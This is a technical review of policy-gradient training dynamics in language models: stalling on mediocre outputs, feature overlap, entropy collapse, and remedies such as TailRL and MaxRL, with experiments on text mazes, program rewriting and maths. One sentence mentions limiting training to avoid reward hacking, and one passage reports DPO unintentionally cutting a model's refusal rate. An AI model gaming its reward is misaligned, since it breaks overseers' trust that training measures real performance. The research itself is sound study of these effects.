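In the draw-by-draw account, much of the stalling comes from bad outputs, whose negative advantages push the policy towards the mediocre one. Mei and Osband test this with an "enlightened gradient" that drops every output with a negative advantage. A softer version, Delightful Policy Gradient, weights each output by a logistic function of the product of its advantage and its surprisal, −log π(y), so that bad outputs count for less as they become rarer. When the policy is near a suboptimal output, every better output then helps it escape towards the best one, or at least does not hinder it.

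For the enlightened gradient with exact updates, they prove that the best output becomes as likely as the mediocre one, or the policy leaves the neighbourhood where the proof applies, within

(4K / (Δε₀)) · log(π₀(mediocre) / π₀(best)).

Here K is the number of outputs, Δ is the gap between the best and mediocre rewards, and ε₀ is the total initial probability of all outputs except the mediocre one. The paper describes this bound as logarithmic in the initial probability ratio, and the delay under the ordinary gradient as potentially exponential.

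The description is too generous, because ε₀ also appears in the denominator. The theorem requires ε₀ to be at most K times the best output's probability. A rarer best output therefore requires a smaller ε₀, and the bound grows slightly faster than the inverse of that probability. With three outputs, a gap of 0.1 and starting probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, the bound is about 27,500 units. Dropping negative advantages stops the best output from losing probability at first, but the upward push on it is still proportional to its own small probability.

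The simulations fit this narrower reading. Mei and Osband used three outputs with rewards of 1, 1 − Δ and 0, started the policy with almost all its probability on the second, and varied Δ from 0.5 to 0.01. The ordinary gradient's escape time grew faster than 1/Δ, while the delightful version's grew roughly in proportion to 1/Δ.

They also give a counterexample for shared parameters. One parameter sets the probability p of an action in two equally common situations. The action earns 10 in the first and −100 in the second, and the alternative earns 0 in both. The ordinary gradient correctly drives p to zero. The enlightened gradient leaves out most of the penalty signal from the second situation and settles at p = 1/11, where the average reward is about −4. Negative advantages reinforce the trap when outputs have separate scores, but a model with shared parameters may need them to learn what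 to avoid.

The modified gradient still helped when Mei and Osband tested it on a neural network. The policy was a small network that chose a digit label for each handwritten image in the MNIST dataset and earned 1 for a correct label. They first trained it to give the same wrong digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then ran 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. With ordinary policy gradient, the final error rose steadily with the length of the bad pretraining. With the delightful version, it stayed flat. They used Adam throughout, and it did not prevent the rise in error under the ordinary gradient. The experiment shows that a neural network trained with sampled gradients can be slow to leave a concentrated policy. It does not test whether an intermediate reward leads the network to such a policy, because supervised training produced the concentrated policy and a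 wrong digit earned nothing.

### Objectives that favour rare successes

Another remedy is to change the objective. Tajwar and colleagues maximise the logarithm of the success probability p, which multiplies each prompt's gradient by 1/p. A prompt solved 1% of the time then gets a weight of 100, and one solved half the time gets a weight of 2. With N samples per prompt, the weight cannot exceed N, and a prompt with no successful sample still contributes nothing. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, and their method, MaxRL, matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks they chose for the main comparison. The rewards were either 0 or 1, so no answer could earn an intermediate score.

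*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to graded rewards. Its method, TailRL, treats each reward level as a threshold and maximises the average log-probability of exceeding it. Within a group of samples, those above each threshold share one unit of credit equally.

TailRL differs from group normalisation when a group contains three reward levels. Suppose a model rewrites a slow program 16 times. Twelve rewrites fail and earn 0, three copy the original and earn 1, and one runs three times as fast and earns 3. Subtracting the mean gives each copy an advantage of 0.625 and the fast program 2.625, about four times as much. Group normalisation divides both by the same number, so the ratio stays the same. TailRL gives 0.0625 and 2.0625, a ratio of 33, so it barely reinforces the copies.

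When only two outputs remain, the methods differ only in speed. The table shows roughly how long the better output takes to reach a probability of one half when the reward gap is 0.5 and each group has 96 samples. It uses average updates and the same small learning rate throughout.

| Starting probability | Plain gradient | Group normalisation | TailRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 1,010 | 60 | 17 |
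| 0.01% | 10,000 | 520 | 110 |

The growth down each column matters more than the comparison across a row, because a developer can retune the learning rate. With unlimited samples, the last row would be 10,000, 100 and 10. With 96 samples per group, group normalisation and TailRL fall well short of that, because most groups don't contain the better output. The plain gradient's average speed does not depend on the group size.

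Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested starting points this poor in text mazes, with 16 samples per maze. A shortest path to the goal earned a reward of 1, and other routes earned partial credit for getting closer. They varied the amount of supervised pretraining so that the initial policy found a shortest path between about 1% and 0.01% of the time. GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably from the poorest starts, while TailRL learned. The methods differed much less when the initial policy was better. At a rate of 0.01%, only about one group of samples in 625 contains a shortest path, so this failure may owe as much to the lack of successful samples as to the policy learning to collect partial credit instead.

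The program-rewriting experiment is closer to the theorem. Qwen3-1.7B was trained to rewrite C++ programs to run faster, and the reward for a correct rewrite was its speedup. Before training, 74.4% of its attempts were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. The reward for an unchanged copy was 1, well above the average but below the reward for a correct, faster program. With 16 samples per program, about 29% of groups would contain a correct, faster rewrite at the start of training if the 2.1% rate were the same for every program.

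GRPO and RLOO both settled on copying. More than 98% of their outputs were correct, and their average reward levelled off just below 1. TailRL reached 2.92 in the same single pass through the data and was still improving. On new programs, the best of 1,024 attempts averaged a 7.7-fold speedup for TailRL, 0.98 for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO.

This supports claims (a) and (b), that training draws a language model towards common mediocre outputs and makes the best ones rarer. At the initial rate, 1,024 attempts would have contained about 21 faster programs on average, but after training with GRPO or RLOO they contained practically none. Because RLOO follows the true gradient on average, GRPO's biases cannot be the whole explanation. The runs lasted about 300 steps, which is too short to show how long the policy would have stayed in this state. GRPO did worse than the calculation with separate scores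 would suggest. One likely reason is that copying works for every program, so training on one prompt makes copying more likely on all the others.

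## Replacing independent features with a neural network

The calculations so far mostly gave each output its own score, so a change to one answer affected the others only through the softmax. In a neural network, an update that makes "Watch the waves roll in" more likely also changes the scores of other answers, because they all depend on the same parameters. This can raise the best answer's probability or lower it further, depending on how its features relate to those of the mediocre one.

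### Overlapping features

In a linear softmax policy, the mediocre output changes the best output's score at a rate equal to the mediocre output's probability times its advantage times the inner product of the two outputs' feature vectors. Shang and colleagues simulated three cases, each with the usual rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The best output started at 5% probability with a feature vector of length 1.5, and the mediocre one started at 50% with a vector of length 1. Only the angle between the two vectors varied, which gave inner products of 1.06, 0 and −1.06.

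The average reward starts at 0, so the best output raises its own score at a rate of 0.05 × 1 × 1.5² = 0.11. The mediocre output adds or subtracts 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.06 = 0.42, nearly four times as much. The last column of the table is again based on three bad outputs sharing the remaining 45%.

| Angle between the feature vectors | Push from the best output itself | Push from the mediocre output | Total | Relative rate of change of the best output's probability |
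|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.11 | +0.42 | 0.54 | +35% |
| 90° | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | −3% |
| 135° | 0.11 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −40% |

With features at 45°, the simulated policy came to favour the best output without stalling. At 135°, it stalled for longer than with features at right angles.

Theorem 3 covers opposed features, meaning a negative inner product c between the best and mediocre outputs, with the bad outputs' features at right angles to all others. The starting conditions resemble those of the original theorem. The lower bound on training time with the ground truth reward now grows as p^(−14/13 − α), where p is again the best output's initial probability and

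α = |c| / (26(‖φ(med)‖² + |c|/2)).

This α lies between 0 and 1/13. With the simulation's vectors it is about 0.027, which hardly changes the bound. The bound for the altered reward still grows only as 1/p, because a mediocre output with a negative advantage now raises the best output's score.

Opposed features can also make the stall permanent, whereas with independent features the policy eventually reaches the optimum. Proposition 3 gives conditions under which the average reward never rises above the mediocre reward, even though some parameter values would make the policy almost always produce the best output. Shang and colleagues adapted the proposition from *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025), by Lin, Mei and others.

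The proposition's conditions can hold without extreme probabilities. In one example, three outputs have rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The best and mediocre outputs have feature vectors of length 1 at an angle of 120°, and the bad output has one of length 0.5 at right angles to both. Starting scores of −2, 1 and 0.5 give probabilities of 3%, 60% and 37%, and these values satisfy the proposition. As the mediocre output displaces the bad one, the best output's score falls half as fast as the mediocre output's score rises. The best output starts 0.08 times as likely as the bad one and never becomes more than 0.22 times as likely, but it would have to be more than nine times as likely for the average reward to exceed 0.8.

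The stall disappears if the feature vectors of the mediocre and best outputs are similar enough. Theorem 4 requires their inner product to lie between the squared length of the mediocre output's vector and the squared length of the best output's vector, as it does in the 45° case. The best output's probability then never falls, and the time to reach a near-optimal reward grows only as 1/p. The theorem applies only when the best output has the longer vector, which is not guaranteed in a language model.

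Lowering the mediocre output's reward can backfire when features are this similar. The mediocre output then has a negative advantage, so training lowers the scores of similar outputs, including the best one. If the inner product of the two outputs' feature vectors exceeds a threshold, the best output never becomes more likely relative to the mediocre one, and the policy never gets close to the optimum. The threshold is an average of the two vectors' squared lengths, each weighted by its output's initial probability times the size of its advantage.

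For this to happen, the altered reward must score the mediocre output strictly below the bad ones. If it scores them all the same, the best output always has the larger weight, so the threshold lies above the midpoint of the two squared lengths, which the vectors' inner product cannot exceed. With equal scores, the threshold in the simulation would be 1.82, but the inner product of two vectors of these lengths cannot exceed 1.5. If the bad outputs earned 0 and the mediocre one −1, the threshold would fall to 1.26, and the inner product would exceed it if the vectors were within about 33° of each other.

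A full-correctness reward scores all failures the same, so the average reward is the probability of a correct answer. Exact gradient flow never lowers the average reward, so with one prompt and exact gradients, this reward cannot make correct answers rarer in any network, linear or not. Partial credit does not guarantee this. The practical lesson for claim (d), that lowering the mediocre reward removes the delay, is to score partly correct answers no lower than other failures.

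The sign of an inner product means little on its own, because adding the same vector to every output's features can turn a negative inner product positive while shifting all the scores equally and leaving the policy unchanged. The comparison that matters is whether the best output resembles the mediocre output more than it resembles the bad ones. The sign captures this in these theorems because the bad outputs' features are at right angles to those of the best and mediocre outputs.

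### What replaces features in a language model

A language model has no fixed feature vector for each answer. The gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to the parameters, g(y) = ∇ log π(y), plays the same part. For any differentiable policy that follows the exact gradient on one prompt,

d log π(y)/dt = Σ π(z) A(z) ⟨g(z), g(y)⟩,

where the sum runs over all outputs, including y itself. In a linear softmax policy, g(y) is the output's feature vector minus the probability-weighted average of all feature vectors, and the equation reproduces the earlier results. It holds exactly for a neural network too, but only at a given instant. The gradients change as the parameters move, so inner products measured at the start of training need not hold later.

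A language model generates one token at a time, so log π(y) is a sum over tokens and ⟨g(z), g(y)⟩ is a sum over every pair of positions in the two answers. If two answers begin with the same tokens, those positions contribute identical gradients, and raising the probability of one answer tends to raise that of the other. At the first position where the answers differ, raising the probability of one token tends to lower that of the other. This is easiest to see in the model's last layer, which turns a hidden embedding (the vector the network computes from the text so far) into scores for the next token. In this layer, the inner product of two tokens' gradients is the inner product of their hidden embeddings multiplied by a factor that depends on the next-token probabilities. If two different tokens each have a probability of one half in the same context, this factor is −0.5.

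A variant of the three-answer example shows how much the position of the fork matters. It keeps the same starting probabilities and rewards, but the policy makes two choices in turn, and each option has its own score in each context.

If the policy first chooses whether to start with a verb and then whether to follow the alphabet, partial credit reinforces a choice required for the correct answer. The correct answer's probability initially grows by about 7% per unit of time, whereas with independent scores it fell by 3.2%. The average reward reaches 0.9 after roughly 90 units, compared with roughly 60 under a full-correctness reward, so the delay is now a factor of about 1.5 instead of ten.

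If the first choice instead separates the verb-only answer from the other two, the correct answer shares its opening with the worst one. Partial credit then shifts probability away from that opening, and the correct answer's probability falls by about 12% per unit of time, nearly four times as fast as with independent scores. The probabilities and rewards are the same in both versions, so claim (b), that attraction to mediocre outputs makes the best ones rarer, depends on whether the mediocre answer shares its opening with the best one.

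Some theory for linear models suggests the same. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies linear models that generate answers token by token. If the base model gives the correct answer a probability of α, the number of reward queries that a variant of policy gradient needs grows roughly as 1/α. Learning answers beyond what the base model can already produce may take a number of queries exponential in the answer's length if only the final answer is rewarded. Rewarding individual steps avoids this. Those rewards go to steps that lead to the correct answer, whereas in the stalling theorem the mediocre output competes with the best one, so the two results do not conflict.

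### One mediocre output or a million

In the theorem, a single mediocre output has most of the probability, whereas a language model spreads the same behaviour over a huge number of texts. Even if each token has a probability of 0.8, a 50-token answer has a probability of only about 0.00001. Many sentences start with a verb and break the alphabet rule, but none of them is common.

With independent features, this spread would remove the attraction. If the 50% mediocre output in the hand-worked simulation were split into 1,000 equally likely outputs, each one's score would rise at 0.0004 instead of 0.4. The best output's score would still rise at 0.05, so its probability would grow from the start, by about 11% per unit of time. Splitting the best and bad outputs just as finely would restore the original balance, but all the changes would be a thousand times slower.

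A class of outputs can attract probability as strongly as a single output only if training on one member raises the probability of the others. Shared parameters make this possible, since a model can learn to start its answers with a verb. But they can also raise the probability of the best answers, which start with a verb too. Whether a language model stalls therefore depends on how much more the mediocre answers resemble one another than they resemble the best ones. The independent-feature theorem does not include this comparison.

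### A test of feature similarity on real models

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested a similarity analysis of this kind on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a reward model and widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred answers. Both probabilities can fall while the gap widens, and other answers then become more likely. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely.

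Their theory treats hidden embeddings as parameters that training can move freely. It predicts how far the preferred answer's probability falls, using the inner products of the two answers' embeddings summed over all pairs of positions. From this they derived a similarity score, then trained models on separate groups of 512 preference pairs, ranging from the least to the most similar. On the UltraFeedback preference dataset, the order of the scores matched the order of the drops in probability exactly in every model. Neither the edit distance between the answers nor the inner product of their final embeddings predicted the drops.

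The score also helped prevent DPO from making a model less safe. Training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. For most of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of the other. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the drop.

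This is good evidence that a simplified analysis of features can predict which answers a real network makes less likely. But DPO lowers the probability of the dispreferred answer, so similarity harms the preferred one, much as it can harm the best output in Theorem 4, whereas training during a stall raises the probability of the mediocre answer, so similarity should help the best one. The DPO experiments confirm the mechanism but do not show how similar mediocre and best answers are in reinforcement learning.

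In one of their measurements, on Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different answers were positive. Answers can still compete through opposed features, because each inner product is multiplied by a factor that can be negative, as it is where two answers diverge.

### How close fine-tuning is to linear

If the gradients g(y) barely changed during fine-tuning, which theorists call the lazy regime, a measurement at the start could predict the whole run. The usual citation is *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023), by Malladi, Wettig and others, which predates GRPO and the current practice of training on checkable rewards.

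More recently, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning directly in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*. They tracked the weights of models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters during training on checkable rewards, along with the log-probabilities of tokens in fixed answers from the base model. They then measured how well a straight line over training steps fitted the path of each weight and each log-probability. Across twelve runs, the median share of variation that the line explained was between 0.73 and 0.87 for both weights and log-probabilities. In a supervised run for comparison, the medians were 0.43 for weights and 0.34 for log-probabilities.

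The paths stayed straight when Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold and when they replaced AdamW, a variant of Adam, with plain gradient descent, so small steps and the choice of optimiser do not fully explain the straightness. Extrapolating from the weights at steps 0 and 300 to predict later weights also improved performance on one mathematics benchmark, up to a target of about step 900. Performance declined for targets beyond that.

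They attribute the straight paths to noise. A reward for the final answer gives little information about individual tokens, so rare patterns cancel out and updates reinforce frequent ones. To test this, they randomly flipped the sign of the training signal for some tokens in supervised training, which raised the median fit for weights from 0.43 to 0.58. This explanation favours claim (a), that training draws the model towards what it already does often. In the three-answer example, the verb-only answer contributes fifteen times as much to the initial score changes as the correct one, so a model that kept moving in its initial direction would mostly learn to start with a verb.

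However, straight paths do not show that the features are fixed. Wang and colleagues assume the lazy regime in their theorem but do not test it, and this assumption is stronger than fixed features. In a linear softmax policy, g(y) is the feature vector of output y minus the policy's average feature vector. As the policy concentrates on the mediocre output, the average moves towards that output's feature vector, and the output's gradient shrinks to nearly zero. A policy that stalls in this way has left the lazy regime, even though its features never changed.

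The paths they measured are also weak evidence about the best outputs. In the hand-worked simulation, the best output's log-probability falls a long way and then recovers, which no straight line fits. A token path of that kind could easily be missing from their data, because the fixed answers came from the base model, which rarely produces the best outputs. They analyzed rewards for correct final answers, not graded rewards. They also found that weights stop moving in straight lines near entropy collapse, when the model's outputs lose most of their variety. A stalled policy has also lost most of its variety, so the linear approximation is least reliable for the policies that the theory of stalling is meant to explain.

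### What holds for any language model

The theorem that Razin and colleagues proved about reward models with low reward variance needs no assumption about features. Under it, the time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least of order

(average initial reward variance)^(−1/3).

The average is over the training prompts, and the variance is of the reward used in training. The bound applies to the increase in any reward, including the ground truth reward. Its constant depends on the size of the increase, the weight of the penalty for drifting, the maximum answer length and how sensitive the network's scores are to its parameters. Razin and colleagues proved the bound by showing that higher derivatives nearly vanish along with the gradient, so the gradient cannot grow again quickly.

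Because of the exponent, a thousandfold drop in variance lengthens the guaranteed time only tenfold. In the hand-worked simulation, the variance falls about 5,000-fold before the best output recovers. Recomputed from that point, the guaranteed time is only about 17 times as long as at the beginning. The actual stall lasts tens of thousands of units of time, far longer than the theorem guarantees.

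The theorem does not establish that mediocre outputs attract probability. It assumes a policy whose rewards already vary little, however it got there. A policy can have low reward variance because it produces mediocre outputs, because it fails almost every time, or because it has already found the best output. Claim (b) requires the best output to lose probability on the way to low variance, and the bound does not imply this.

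The theorem is even weaker for a stall on a single prompt, because it uses the reward variance averaged over prompts. If the model has settled on mediocre answers to one prompt while rewards on the others still vary widely, the average variance stays high and the theorem guarantees almost nothing. That is reasonable, since updates from the other prompts may change the model's answers to the stalled one.

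### Many prompts

With many prompts, the equation for d log π(y)/dt also averages over all of them. An answer to one prompt gains or loses probability depending on how its gradient overlaps with the gradients of answers to the other prompts. This can make a stall much worse. Suppose 1,000 prompts each start like the three-answer example, and the mediocre behaviour is the same habit everywhere, such as copying a program unchanged, while the best answer is different for each prompt. All 1,000 prompts reinforce the habit but only one reinforces each best answer, so the mediocre score rises about 15,000 times as fast as any best answer's, instead of fifteen times.

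Sharing helps when the best answers to different prompts use the same skill. The model learns that skill about fifteen times as fast from a prompt on which it keeps to the alphabet 30% of the time as from one on which it does so 1.4% of the time. If the skill transfers fully, training on easier prompts can get the model past its plateau on the harder one.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified one-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The model must apply a list of operations in order, and it earns a reward only if the final result is right. It already knows each operation but has to learn which one comes next. Problems that are too long for the untrained model give it almost no gradient, but it can learn to solve them by training on a mixture of lengths.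 If each length is only a modest multiple of the previous one, the model progresses smoothly from shorter problems to longer ones. If the jumps are large, it plateaus for long periods and then improves suddenly. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for another simplified transformer. The model is given the links of two chains and a starting point, and must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. If enough training examples start near the end, the model learns through policy gradient, in polynomial time, to follow the chain link by link, and this works on longer examples too. It learns this direct route even though wandering back and forth along the chain can earn almost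 as much reward. Without examples that start near the end, the model's behaviour barely changes even after exponential time. Ran-Milo and colleagues also found support for the role of simple examples when they trained Qwen-based models on mathematics problems.

In both theories, only correct final answers earn reward, so there is no mediocre output that could attract the policy. Huang and colleagues also assume that a wrong sequence of operations almost never gives the right result by accident. Their plateaus come from a lack of signal on hard problems, whereas a stalled policy gets a signal that favours the wrong answers. The two are hard to tell apart on a curve of average reward over many prompts. Adding easier problems should shorten a plateau caused by a lack of signal. It would help a stalled policy only if those problems taught a skill that the best answers need, and it could prolong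 the stall if they rewarded the mediocre output.

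## Whether language models concentrate on mediocre outputs during training

When the toy model stalls, its policy becomes nearly deterministic. In the hand-worked simulation, the mediocre output's probability exceeds 99.9% before the best output recovers, and by then the reward variance has almost vanished. Language models may never become that concentrated. Razin and colleagues noted in 2025 that softmax gradients vanish when a policy is nearly deterministic, but thought this had little relevance to reinforcement learning from human feedback, because language models "rarely produce near-deterministic distributions". Four of the six authors later co-wrote the paper that contains the stalling theorem.

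The remark fits the kind of training studied in the 2025 paper. Developers usually run policy gradient on a reward model for only a few epochs, to avoid reward hacking, and the paper's main experiments lasted six. But training on checkable tasks can continue for thousands of steps, often without a penalty for drifting from the initial policy.

### Entropy over long runs

Researchers usually use entropy to measure how concentrated a language model has become. For a single token, entropy is −Σ π log π, summed over the possible next tokens, where π is the probability the model gives each one. It is 0 if one token is certain and 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if two tokens each have probability 1/2. Training logs normally show the average over all the tokens the model generates.

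Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked entropy in 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics and programming problems, with eight samples per prompt and no penalty for drifting from the base model. Without intervention, entropy dropped steeply at the start of every run and then kept falling towards zero. The first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the average loss of entropy and 76% of the average gain in validation performance. By step 800, a third of the way through training, both figures were above 93%.

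Validation performance R closely followed the curve R = −a exp(H) + b, where H is entropy and the constants a and b depend on the model and the data. On this curve, performance reaches its limit of b − a when entropy falls to zero. These models stopped improving as they became nearly deterministic about individual tokens.

This resembles a stall, but entropy falls in the same way whether the favoured outputs are mediocre or excellent. A softmax policy's entropy changes at the rate

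dH/dt = −Cov(log π(y), ds(y)/dt),

where the covariance is over outputs drawn from the policy. Entropy therefore falls when the scores of already common outputs rise fastest. In the three-answer example, partial credit initially lowers entropy by 0.038 nats per unit of time, while a full-correctness reward raises it slightly because it favours a rare answer. But entropy would also fall if the common answer were the best one.

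Cui and colleagues grouped prompts by how often the model answered them correctly and found the largest covariance on the easiest prompts. This suggests that their models were mostly concentrating on correct answers.

The plateau was below what the same models could reach. KL-Cov, a method that penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance, raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Keeping entropy up was not enough by itself. A standard entropy bonus could hold entropy steady but did not beat the other baselines, and a penalty for drifting made performance worse. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that raising the upper clipping limit prevented the entropy collapse but not a later stall in performance.

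Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found no stable relation between entropy and accuracy. In the smaller model, the method with the highest average accuracy also had one of the lowest final entropies. Low entropy is therefore not a reliable sign of a stall, although small differences between methods mean little because each method was run with only one random seed.

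### One string or one strategy

A model with low token entropy can still write many different answers, because the entropy of a complete answer adds up over its tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and treats this as a collapse. If the figures are in nats per token, a 500-token answer would still have an entropy of 35 nats, equivalent to a choice among about 10¹⁵ equally likely texts. A model would need an average probability of more than 99.9999% per token to give one particular 500-token answer the probability that the mediocre output reaches in the simulation. The objection that language models are rarely near-deterministic therefore still holds for exact strings of that length.

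However, the average reward and the reward variance depend only on how much probability the policy gives to each reward level. Suppose a model answers the prompt about the sea with 10,000 different, equally likely sentences that start with a verb and break the alphabet rule, and these sentences have a combined probability of 99.9%. The policy's entropy is more than 9 nats, but in about 91% of groups of 96 samples, every answer gets a reward of 0.5, so the group gives no reward gradient.

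An identity that Yu and colleagues use separates the two kinds of variety. If a deterministic checker assigns reward R to answer Y, then

H(Y) = H(R) + Σ P(R = r) H(Y | R = r).

They state the decomposition for rewards of 0 and 1, but it holds for any number of reward levels. The first term, H(R), is uncertainty about the reward, and the second is variety among answers that earn the same reward. In a stall, H(R) is close to zero because nearly all the probability is on one intermediate reward, while the second term can be large or small. H(R) is also close to zero when a model always succeeds or always fails, so to identify a stall, an engineer also needs to know which reward level the samples earn.

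So as long as mediocre answers reinforce one another through shared parameters, stalling requires the model to concentrate on one kind of behaviour, not on a single string.

The program-rewriting experiment by Ramasubramanian and colleagues is the clearest case of a language model concentrating on mediocre outputs. As the models trained with GRPO and RLOO settled on copying, the entropy of the outcome (wrong, correct but no faster, or correct and faster), pooled over all programs, fell from 0.64 nats to about 0.1 or less. An unchanged copy of a given program is also a single specific text, so the model came close to the toy state even when each distinct string is counted as a separate output. The two-constraint runs by Shang and colleagues may be another case.

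### What trained models settle on

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models from scratch so that they could trace each answer's format back to the pretraining data. The data included up to three sets of worked mathematics problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in two recognisable styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, mostly with PPO and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer.

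A 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three formats switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's within the first pass through the problems, which was also when its accuracy rose most. By the end, the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts had fallen slightly. With a tenfold larger penalty for drifting, the model still gave some answers in ordinary language and that share stayed stable, while accuracy per attempt was similar.

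A format has no reward of its own, but its success rate serves as one. A format that gives the right answer 30% of the time is mediocre if another gives it 50% of the time. In most runs, the favoured format was the one with the highest initial accuracy, so it was the best available by this measure.

One model settled on a mediocre answer format during fine-tuning. When the pretraining data included four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, 62% of the model's initial answers were in that dataset's format and 28% were in TinyGSM's, but fine-tuning moved the model to TinyGSM's format. With eight copies, the initial shares were similar and answers in TinyGSM's format were more accurate, yet the model settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format. Its accuracy ended lower than that of the model pretrained on four copies, and declined further towards the end of fine-tuning.

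This run supports claim (a), that training draws a language model towards common mediocre outputs. The toy equations can produce this result only in a narrow range. If a policy chose between only two formats with separate scores and fixed success rates, the exact gradient would favour the better format, however rare it was. The worse format can gain on the better one only if the policy also produces even worse outputs. If the worse format makes up 62% of answers, the better format 28%, and the other 10% are always wrong, the better format loses ground to the worse one at first only if its success rate is less than about 9% higher in relative terms.

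Success rates also change during training, whereas the toy model holds them fixed. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three formats settled on ordinary language, even though this was its least common format at the start and the TinyGSM format was more accurate. It ended up more accurate than the smaller model pretrained on the same data. The larger model may have settled on ordinary language because it had more room to improve in that format. If so, initial frequencies and rewards are not enough to predict which format a model settles on.

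Yu and colleagues grouped correct answers by mathematical strategy rather than by format. One of their six methods, GTPO, brought token entropy close to zero early in training, but the models kept 84% and 86% of their effective number of correct strategies, a count that gives less weight to rarely used strategies. Models trained with the other methods kept between 89% and nearly 100%. The models lost variety in wording much faster than variety in strategy. However, GTPO reduced the share of benchmark problems that the 3-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 64 attempts, from 92.8% to 85.6%. Because the strategy count covers only correct answers, it does not show whether the model moved to a mediocre approach on the problems it no longer solved.

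d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, used tasks for which a program identifies both whether an answer is correct and which solution it represents, such as a particular colouring of a graph. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with three methods on five tasks, the variety of correct solutions fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. On the Python task, the model initially solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, this number was as low as 22.

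They also measured seven frontier models without training them further. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, gave eight answers to each of 128 graph-colouring problems. All 1,024 answers were correct, and 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem gave the same colouring. The model's most common colouring for each problem must therefore have a probability of about 95% or more on average. This shows that a current language model can be close to deterministic on short final answers. But because the answers were all correct, it is not concentration on mediocre outputs. The test also does not show how much of the concentration came from reinforcement learning.

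Correct answers can also become rarer when the reward gives no partial credit. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of mathematics problems for 20 epochs, rewarding only correct answers. By the end, 64.3% of the training weight was on problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16.0%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average accuracy per attempt on two other benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

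These losses were on benchmark problems outside the training set, so they must have come from updates on other prompts. Such updates could lower the probability of the best answers, which is claim (b), even if no mediocre output attracted the policy. Checking for that fall is therefore a weaker test of the theory.

### Concentration without a mediocre reward

Equal rewards are enough to make a policy concentrate. Suppose two correct outputs each earn 1, all failures earn 0, and every output has its own score. If the total probability of a correct answer is p, both correct outputs have an advantage of 1 − p, so the gap between their scores grows at the rate

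(π₁ − π₂)(1 − p).

The more common solution keeps pulling ahead for as long as the model makes mistakes. The same feedback operates in a stall, but here the solution the policy neglects is no better than the one it favours. Losing such solutions can still reduce accuracy. When d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution and trained on all of them equally, a 0.5-billion-parameter model solved 90% more problems within eight attempts than it did with a standard variant of GRPO. Training with the GRPO variant had levelled off well below what the model could achieve, even though no answer earned an intermediate reward.

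A weak penalty for drifting allows the same outcome. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with three-symbol sequences, nine of which pass a check. As the penalty weakens, the trained policy's outputs pass almost every time, but its entropy falls from about 3.1 to 0.04 and nearly all its probability goes to one of the nine passing sequences.

The training method also affects entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) showed that the upper clipping limit lowers entropy in mathematics training, while the lower limit raises it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy also depends on the diversity of the training data and the use of samples from an earlier version of the policy.

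An older dispute about machine translation concerned the same problem. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2020) argued in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that reinforcement learning mainly made already likely tokens more likely. It seemed to help only where the model was already close to the correct translation. Giving every translation the same reward produced gains similar to those from a real measure of quality, which suggested that the reward contributed little.

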